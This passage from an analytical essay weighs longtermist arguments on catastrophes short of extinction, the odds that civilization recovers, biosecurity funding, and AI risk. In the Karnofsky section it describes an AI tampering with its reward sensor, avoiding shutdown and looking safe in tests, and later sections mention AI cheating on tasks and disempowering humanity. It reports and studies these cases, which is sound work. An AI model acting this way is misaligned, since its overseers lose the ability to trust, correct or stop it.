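Her estimates also depend heavily on the factor of 5 to 10 for institutions and values, which she calls very speculative. Without it, the pessimistic estimate of the wait rises to about 165,000 years and the chance of recovery falls to 84%. Beckstead worried that a catastrophe would destroy these institutions, so someone who shares that worry can't take much reassurance from her figures.

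Rodriguez published the draft more than two years after she stopped working on it, and warned that parts were probably substantially wrong. She had come to think that permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

Her odds also cover only natural threats, not the weapons that Beckstead feared people would still have during a long stall. If such weapons carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), they would add almost 10% over a century, far more than natural threats would add over tens of thousands of years. The odds also concern only technology, so a rebuilt industrial civilization under a permanent tyranny would count as a success.

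### Facing the same dangers twice

A disaster that kills 99.9% of people could threaten the long-run future even if the chance of regaining today's technology is well above 95%. In an argument from late 2025, humanity builds superintelligent AI and solves the alignment problem, meaning that the AI reliably does what people want. A war or pandemic then destroys those systems and sets technology back by a century or more. People eventually have to build superintelligence again, and the next attempt could fail. Some longtermists call this extra danger Sisyphus risk.

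Let *p* be the chance of an existential catastrophe on the first attempt, and *q* the chance of a severe setback if the first attempt succeeds. Assume that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. For the second attempt to end in catastrophe, humanity must survive the first, suffer a setback, and then fail, which has a probability of (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*. The total risk is therefore

*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*

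If *p* and *q* are both 10%, the total is 10.9%, so the possibility of a setback adds almost a percentage point.

The effect can be proportionally much larger for a danger that rarely causes extinction. Suppose nuclear war has a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly, and a 5% chance of causing a severe setback after superintelligence arrives. If the second attempt carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, the setback adds 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. The total risk from nuclear war is then about 0.6%, six times the direct risk.

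In this example, the *r* for the setback itself is 10%, five times the break-even value. But that applies only to a disaster that comes after superintelligence. An earlier disaster delays the first attempt instead of adding another, so it does harm in this way only if the delayed attempt is more dangerous than it would have been. If a poorer and less careful world faced a 20% risk instead of our 5%, the chance of success would fall from 95% to 80%, and *r* would be about 16%. If the survivors were more careful than we are, *r* could be negative.

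One good objection to the argument is that the 10% could reflect ignorance rather than real chance. If it reflects real chance, like tossing a fair coin, the second toss is as risky as the first. But if a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which, landing heads once means it always will. If alignment is like the second coin, success on the first attempt shows that the problem is solvable with roughly the methods people use, and a second attempt adds little risk. The 10% probably reflects both chance and ignorance, so using it in full again overstates the danger. Engineered pandemics look more like the fair coin, since surviving one period of danger doesn't guarantee surviving the next.

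Another objection is that survivors would keep what they had learned about alignment. Digital records are fragile (some drives begin to lose data after a few years without power), and few people have the practical expertise. But files are easy to copy, the most important ideas might fit in a short book, and a recovering society would have strong economic reasons to study the previous civilization. The worst outcome would be if knowledge of how to build powerful AI survived better than knowledge of how to make it safe.

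A severe setback may also be unlikely. Robots wouldn't get sick in a pandemic and don't depend on farms. A few surviving machines could preserve expertise in almost every field, and aligned superintelligence might prevent most disasters. A 10% chance of a severe setback therefore looks high for a world in which such systems are common. That estimate is more plausible for the first years, when rival states might control different systems and defences against new weapons might still be incomplete.

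Setbacks could also happen more than once. If every attempt has the same *p* and *q*, the eventual risk *E* satisfies *E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which gives *E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*). If *p* and *q* are both 10%, *E* is 11%, barely more than with a single setback. If *p* stays at 10% but *q* is 50%, *E* is 18%.

Arepo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, models repeated collapse in more detail in *two tools for rethinking existential risk*. He describes two calculators that represent history as moves between states, such as preindustrial life, industrial life, and a dangerous period like the present, when people can wreck their own civilization. Users enter the chance of each move, and the simpler calculator works out how likely humanity is to end up settled across several star systems. He assumes that nearly all the future's value depends on reaching that outcome.

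This gives *r* directly. In one sample run, the chance of reaching the stars is 52% from today's position and 23% from a preindustrial state, so *r* is (52 − 23) / 52, or 56%. For a fall to an industrial state, *r* is 48%. Both values are more than twenty times the break-even value.

Arepo says that the inputs are guesses and nobody should take the sample too seriously, but it does show where he and Rodriguez differ. In the same run, a civilization that has rebuilt today's dangerous technology has only a 28% chance of reaching the stars, compared with 52% for ours. Most of the loss therefore comes after the point where her calculation stops.

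A rebuilt civilization might have worse odds because it spends longer in danger. If the chance of collapse is 0.1% each year and our civilization needs another 40 years to reach safety, it has a 96% chance of getting there without a collapse. At the same annual risk, a rebuilt civilization would have an 89% chance, because it would have to go through the whole dangerous period, which might take 120 years. If depleted fuels and metals made its progress four times slower, the period would last 480 years and its chance would be 62%, which is about 36% lower than ours in relative terms.

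The slowdown is the weakest part of this reasoning. Survivors could reuse already refined metal, at least until it corrodes, and Rodriguez thinks there are enough resources to rebuild once or even a few times. The calculation also counts every further collapse as final, although people might recover again.

### Recovering technology without the same values

Arepo's calculators omit, by design, how well people would live among the stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), published by the research organization Forethought, gives a way to include it by dividing the long-run effect of an action into two parts. Existential impact comes from changing the chance of an existential catastrophe, and trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if no such catastrophe happens.

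Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if it is avoided. If an action changes them from *P*<sub>0</sub> and *K*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>1</sub>, its total effect is

(*P*<sub>1</sub> − *P*<sub>0</sub>)*K*<sub>0</sub> + *P*<sub>1</sub>(*K*<sub>1</sub> − *K*<sub>0</sub>)

The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5% less valuable through permanent authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the government adds 1 through existential impact and subtracts 5 through trajectory impact, so someone who looked only at existential risk would support it even though it does more harm than good.

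The same arithmetic applies to disasters. If we ignore all other risks and a collapse leaves a 97% chance of regaining technology, as in Rodriguez's pessimistic case, the existential loss is 3%. If the rebuilt civilization is on average 10% less valuable than ours would have been, a figure invented for illustration, the trajectory loss is 97% × 10%, or 9.7%. Together these make *r* nearly 13%, and about three-quarters of it comes from futures in which technology fully recovers.

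*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the assumption that every surviving civilization would end up with much the same values. If that assumption held, the trajectory term would be close to zero. But a dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change their mind. Groups with different values might divide space between them, and the future could then be anywhere from nearly worthless to nearly ideal. Decisions about advanced AI, a world government or the ownership of space could make such differences permanent, which adds weight to Beckstead's fear that a catastrophe would change who makes those decisions.

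It is harder to say whether a rebuilt civilization would be worse than ours. The present world is unusually democratic and liberal by historical standards, so a rebuilt one would probably be less so, though there has been only one industrial civilization to judge from. Rodriguez also notes that norms and institutions often last longer than tools, which would help both good and bad values survive a collapse.

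All these estimates concern disasters far worse than a typical level 1 event. The last column of the table shows what share of level 1 events would have to lead to each kind of collapse for *r* to reach 2%, if they did no other lasting harm.

| Estimate | What happens | Loss if it happens | Share of level 1 events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez, most pessimistic main figure | Return to hunting and gathering | 3% | 67% |
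| Second attempt at superintelligence, with a 10% risk | Severe setback after the first success | 10% | 20% |
| *two tools for rethinking existential risk*, sample run | Return to industrial or preindustrial life | 48% or 56% | About 4% |

Few level 1 events are likely to cause a complete collapse. Rodriguez would expect food, water and power systems to keep running in at least some places even if half of humanity died, provided the disaster spared infrastructure and the climate. On her figures, the chance of failing to regain technology is far below the break-even value. In Arepo's sample run, it would reach that value if about one in 25 level 1 events caused a collapse, which is plausible if many of those events are large nuclear wars.

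Otherwise, Beckstead's case has to rest mainly on harm to values, institutions and the balance of power, which can happen without a collapse. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity and left every industry working would still reach the break-even value if it made the future 2% less valuable on average. None of these models estimates how likely that is.

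## The exception for AI and the choice of grants

Even if level 1 and level 2 events threatened the long-run future equally, a donor would still have to work out where the next dollar does more good. Carl Shulman made this point in a comment on the GiveWell post the day it appeared. He agreed that the two threats were often of similar size. But he argued that institutions mostly didn't give extinction the extra priority its long-run importance warranted, and that some of the worst scenarios, such as nuclear winter and extreme climate change, had almost no scientific literature. Someone who looked specifically at the extinction-level part of each risk might therefore find useful work that nobody was doing.

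How neglected a threat is can matter more than whether *r* is 1% or 5%. Suppose the two threats are equally large, the world spends $100 million a year on one and $1 million on the other, and each doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk. An extra dollar then does 100 times as much good when spent on the neglected one.

Beckstead replied the next day that he had written about importance because people who favoured a level 2 focus had mostly argued from importance. He then went through the risks and concluded that level 1 events were about as neglected as level 2 events:

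- **AI:** Very few people worked on losing control of AI agents, and very few worked on governments or others using AI as a weapon or a tool of oppression.
- **Pandemics:** Hardly anyone discussed a natural pandemic that kills everyone, which seemed reasonable because it is so unlikely. Engineered pandemics got much less work than natural ones, whether or not they threatened extinction.
- **Nuclear war:** Nuclear winter got little discussion, and preventing the worst kind would mainly mean preventing a war between the United States and Russia. Beckstead's casual impression was that Iran and South Asia got more attention, though governments and philanthropists still put substantial effort into US-Russian issues.
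- **Geoengineering:** Both levels got very little attention. He knew of no discussion of extinction at all, and accepted that this was a difference.
- **Atomically precise manufacturing:** Every aspect of this hypothetical technology, which would build objects atom by atom, got extremely little attention.

Beckstead thought Shulman's point was most convincing for disaster shelters, which might let a few people survive an event that would otherwise kill everyone. But his earlier study had found relatively limited potential for further work on them. Shulman called these good points and added that neglect is only one of several factors to multiply together, and that shelters already had plenty of funding for other reasons.

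The exchange ended in agreement, but Beckstead's list is fairly weak evidence because he gave no spending figures. He also conceded that the more extinction-prone part of engineered pandemics, nuclear winter and geoengineering got less attention than the rest. His reply works best for engineered pandemics, where a donor can find neglected work without choosing between the two levels.

### The argument in biosecurity

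Open Philanthropy had put biosecurity first in March 2015. Two years later the journal *Health Security* published several pieces on global catastrophic biological risks, including *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* by Jaime Yassif (2017), who worked on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy. Yassif concentrated on pandemics that could kill more than 100 million people, a threshold close to the bottom of level 1. She expected a pandemic on that scale to make other systems fail, which would make it worse, and thought engineered pathogens might be more dangerous than natural ones. She wanted practical work on diagnostic tools and broad-spectrum antivirals.

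Beckstead's post was part of this discussion. *On Defining GCBRs*, a Stanford commentary by Palmer, Tiu and colleagues in the same journal, cites it next to a paper by Bostrom. But the citation doesn't show that the post changed anyone's grants.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, built their case on extinction instead. Theirs is the $250 billion programme whose benefits Thorstad recalculated. It would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards for a century. They calculated the cost of saving a year of life as

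*C* / (*N* × *L* × *R*)

where *C* is the cost, *N* the expected number of events in a century, *L* the years of life lost in each, and *R* the share of the risk that the programme removes. They assumed that it would remove 20% of ordinary biological risks but only 1% of extinction risk, since anyone trying to kill everybody would design a pathogen to defeat medicine. Extinction would cost about 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. Even on their most cautious estimates, reducing extinction risk came out at least 100 times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity.

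That result doesn't help in choosing between level 1 and level 2, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie compare extinction with attacks that kill at most 100,000 people. They have a category for disasters that kill around 100 million, but leave it out of the cost comparison.

Their formula can supply the missing estimate. Suppose there is a 5% chance per century of a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions, and *r* is 2%, so each one means a loss of 2% of 10<sup>16</sup> years of life. If the programme removes 20% of this level 1 risk, it saves 0.05 × (0.02 × 10<sup>16</sup>) × 0.2, or 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> years, at about $0.125 per year of life. That equals their best figure for extinction, which assumes a 2% risk per century. The expected loss from extinction is 20 times larger in this example, but the programme removes a 20 times larger share of the level 1 risk. If it removed only 1% of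 that risk, as it does for extinction, the cost would rise to $2.50 per year of life, still within the $0.125 to $5 range for extinction in the same model.

Two of their three models also depend on something like *r*. In one, they assume that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by research on dangerous pathogens leads to an existential catastrophe, including through a permanent collapse. In the other, they assume that 10% of attacks and wars that kill more than 5 billion people eventually end in extinction, because society breaks down or for similar reasons. They call the one-in-10,000 figure somewhat arbitrary and very conservative. But in both models, much of the danger to future generations comes from disasters that people at first survive, which is what Beckstead was worried about.

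The two approaches also lead to similar work. Like Yassif, Millett and Snyder-Beattie favour broad-spectrum treatments and diagnostics that can detect an unknown pathogen. Because they focus on extinction, they emphasize planning for the worst case and preventing arms races more than Yassif does. In 2017 the international ban on biological weapons had a support staff of three and a budget of less than $1 million a year.

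Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* says the programme aims to reduce the threat of "a major global disruption", which is not limited to extinction, through disease surveillance, policy development and the governance of research that could also help people make weapons. Longterm Wiki reports that the programme, now Coefficient Giving's biosecurity fund, has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million in total.

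### What Beckstead excepted

Beckstead's exception for AI is narrow. He doubted that his first premise, that mass death is much more likely than extinction, holds for AI, but he didn't call AI the largest risk. He compared a lesser catastrophe, in which people use extremely powerful AI to disrupt geopolitics, with an extinction event caused by the creation of an extremely powerful agent with misaligned values. He thought misuse was arguably more likely, but called this his most debatable comparison and allowed that the two might be about equally likely.

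If extinction and misuse are equally likely, the break-even *r* is 100%, so extinction is the greater threat unless misuse would destroy everything of value. But an *r* of at least 10% puts the two threats within a factor of ten of each other. An *r* of 10% would be high for a pandemic, since survivors could rebuild, but less so for a regime that uses AI to make its power permanent, because there might be no recovery. A dual focus could therefore make sense for AI too, though because the damage would last rather than because the lesser catastrophe is much more likely.

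Such a regime wouldn't have to kill hundreds of millions of people, or anyone. Beckstead partly acknowledged this when he described misuse as "a level 1 event or perhaps a negative trajectory change". His two levels are defined by deaths, so they don't cover a takeover that ruins the future without killing anyone.

Shulman found a similar problem with level 2. He pointed out that an AI catastrophe is much more likely to end the human species than to end technological civilization, because the AI would still be there. Most of the long-run loss would then come from the AI civilization that replaced us, which might be much less valuable than the one humans would have built, or might also die out.

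This changes the arithmetic, which has so far counted extinction as a loss of 100%. If an AI civilization would be worth a share *v* of what humanity could have achieved, the loss is 1 − *v*. For example, if *v* is 40%, the loss is 60%. If the AI civilization contained more suffering than good, *v* would be negative and the loss would be greater than 100%. Brian Tomasik raised this possibility in a comment on a later GiveWell post. He wrote that an AI that wiped us out would probably go on to settle space, while other causes of extinction would leave space empty of life from Earth.

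The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in his comments on Michelle Hutchinson's (2026) post, *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He thinks that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humans survive past 2100 is above 50%, and maybe 80% or more. Current civilization uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and a small surviving population would need far less, so a few AIs with a slight preference for keeping humans around would be enough to ensure survival. They might care about us a little, want to keep a promise they had made to win human support, or want to study us.

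MacAskill therefore thinks AI safety is about who guides the future, since AI would spread to the stars in essentially every such case. He gives a less than 1% chance to an event by 2100 that permanently stops life from Earth from spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance to an event that meaningfully changes the value of the long-term future.

Tristan Katz disagrees in a comment on the same page, and thinks there are quite compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result of disempowerment. Another commenter, Linch, mostly agrees with MacAskill but expects either fewer than 5% or more than 95% of people to die. Hutchinson notes that an AI's goals might be so unlike ours that the future it creates doesn't include us.

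MacAskill's argument works well against the idea that a secure superintelligence would kill everyone for raw materials, since the gain would be tiny. It is weaker for the period before the AI is secure, when people might still be able to stop it. Muehlhauser's argument was about humans as a threat, and people who own only one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources could still be dangerous.

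However, this disagreement matters less for the long-run future than it seems to. If an AI with worthless goals controls everything from now on, nearly all of humanity's potential is lost whether it kills 8 billion people or lets them live. The death toll is therefore a poor guide to *r*, even though it is a good guide to how terrible the event would be for people alive today.

### From a promised sequel to a priority

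Beckstead wrote several times in his post that Open Philanthropy planned to say more about AI. He returned to the subject seven weeks later in GiveWell's *Differential technological development* (2015), named after Bostrom's term for choosing which technologies to speed up or slow down. Beckstead wanted to know whether faster progress in AI would make extinction more or less likely. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, but safe AI might protect people from all the other risks.

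Beckstead's model used a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 19%, of which AI accounted for 5 percentage points. He spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks. Reaching safe AI a year sooner then removes 14/85, or about 0.165, percentage points of risk. This is 3.3% of the 5-point risk from AI, so speeding AI up by a year reduces total risk unless it makes AI more than 3.3% riskier.

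More generally, if AI is *k* times as risky as everything else combined, speeding it up by *X* years breaks even when the risk from AI grows by a fraction *X* / (85*k*). In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. Each year of speed-up would then add 0.125 points of AI risk and remove 0.165 points of other risk, so speeding up AI would lower the total risk. With the experts' medians from the 2022 tournament, AI accounts for 3 points of a 6% total, so *k* is 1 and the break-even increase for one year falls to about 1.2%. Tomasik put *k* close to 10, which lowers the break-even increase to about 0.12%.

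Beckstead had little confidence in the survey's numbers and drew no firm conclusion. He noted that the risks wouldn't be spread evenly, and that people could still use nuclear weapons after safe AI arrived. The model also covered only extinction, so he couldn't use it to settle whether AI belongs under a dual focus. He explained that the people most worried about AI were thinking mainly of extinction.

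The decision to make AI a priority came in 2016, and Holden Karnofsky made the case for it. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), published on 6 May, gave a forecast and defined transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that could do everything human scientists do to develop a technology with that effect would probably qualify. So would AI that could, at about the cost of employing people, do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs or the work that earns more than half of total wages.

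He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. The best survey he knew of, from 2014, implied a similar or higher chance, but he gave it limited weight because he thought most of the answers were off the cuff. He relied more on detailed talks with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young researchers who were also friends.

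In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky then applied Open Philanthropy's three tests for a cause: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He considered the cause important mainly because of two kinds of risk. Authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power could misuse AI, and the damage might be permanent. A capable system could also cause an accident by pursuing a badly specified goal. For example, a system trained to maximize a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and to avoid being shut down. It could look safe in every test because it would discover this strategy only once it had access to the real world. Karnofsky didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, but he thought the stakes made even a modest chance important.

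He thought the field was neglected because few experienced machine-learning researchers worked on these risks. His main doubt had long been tractability, since early work on a distant technology could easily be useless. He changed his mind after learning about technical problems that people could already study, and because 20 years no longer seemed too soon. The commitment was mostly senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He worried that he and his colleagues might be in an echo chamber, and that publicity could lead to premature regulation.

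Little of Karnofsky's case for AI depends on Beckstead's argument. Karnofsky's two kinds of risk resemble the two scenarios in Beckstead's exception, and he used the same definition of a global catastrophic risk, based on lasting effects. He cited that definition as one reason to put less weight on job losses from automation. But he never discussed whether civilization would recover from mass death, or whether level 1 events are much more common than extinction. Someone who set *r* to zero for every pandemic and war could still accept his whole case for AI.

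Half of Karnofsky's 20 years have now passed, and his 10% looks low. By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Coding alone wouldn't meet his test, which is that AI could do all the work of scientists without human help.

### From extinction to power

As AI has advanced, some longtermists have focused less on extinction. In May 2026 Hutchinson wrote that people who had mainly tried to prevent human extinction a decade earlier were now much more worried about a few people using AI to gain extreme power.

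She found three changes in the world that could justify this. Alignment looks more promising than many people expected, since AI systems understand human requests well and their failures, such as cheating to finish a task, are often intelligible. AI has also improved steadily and fairly fast, which gives ambitious people time to plan how to control it but may not give governments time to adapt. And the US government is in a worse state than she had hoped, with less respect for the separation of powers and unusual opposition to safety laws.

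She isn't sure that these reasons explain the change. Power concentration is easier to explain to the public than extinction, and the turmoil on OpenAI's board made the danger easier to picture. Tobias Häberli, a commenter, thinks the starting point was unusual, because effective altruists were more focused on extinction two or three years ago than they were a decade ago.

The evidence that priorities have changed is also weak. MacAskill surveyed people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, and the 16 who replied ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. He also guessed that, within effective altruism and AI safety, work on AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on power concentration. If so, some of the shift could be a response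 to how neglected power concentration is, the consideration Shulman raised in 2015.

Hutchinson thanks Beckstead, among others, for ideas behind her post, but nothing in it shows that his 2015 argument caused the change. Beckstead feared that a disaster that killed hundreds of millions could let an authoritarian regime take over, whereas the people Hutchinson describes fear that AI could make such a takeover possible without any disaster first.

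Her own main doubt is whether anyone can predictably affect the very distant future except by preventing extinction. The effects of most actions fade within years or centuries. Dictators have usually lost power at or before their deaths. She accepts that AI might remove this limit, for instance by making a ruler effectively immortal, but rapid technological change has also tended to destabilize those in power.

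Ben Millwood replied with a point like Thorstad's, that preventing extinction has a lasting effect only if the risk later falls and stays low. The usual reason to expect the risk to fall is that humanity will spread through space, where no single disaster could reach everyone. But spreading through space could protect a tyranny or a bad set of values just as well as it protects the species.

Vasco Grilo objected that neither side can claim a long-run benefit just because a change is permanent. Even if a ban on keeping chickens in cages lasts forever, a campaign for the ban may have only brought it forward by 3 to 10 years, so the campaign's benefit is a few years of better treatment. Likewise, to claim a long-run benefit for work against extinction or tyranny, a donor would have to show that nobody else would have prevented it later.
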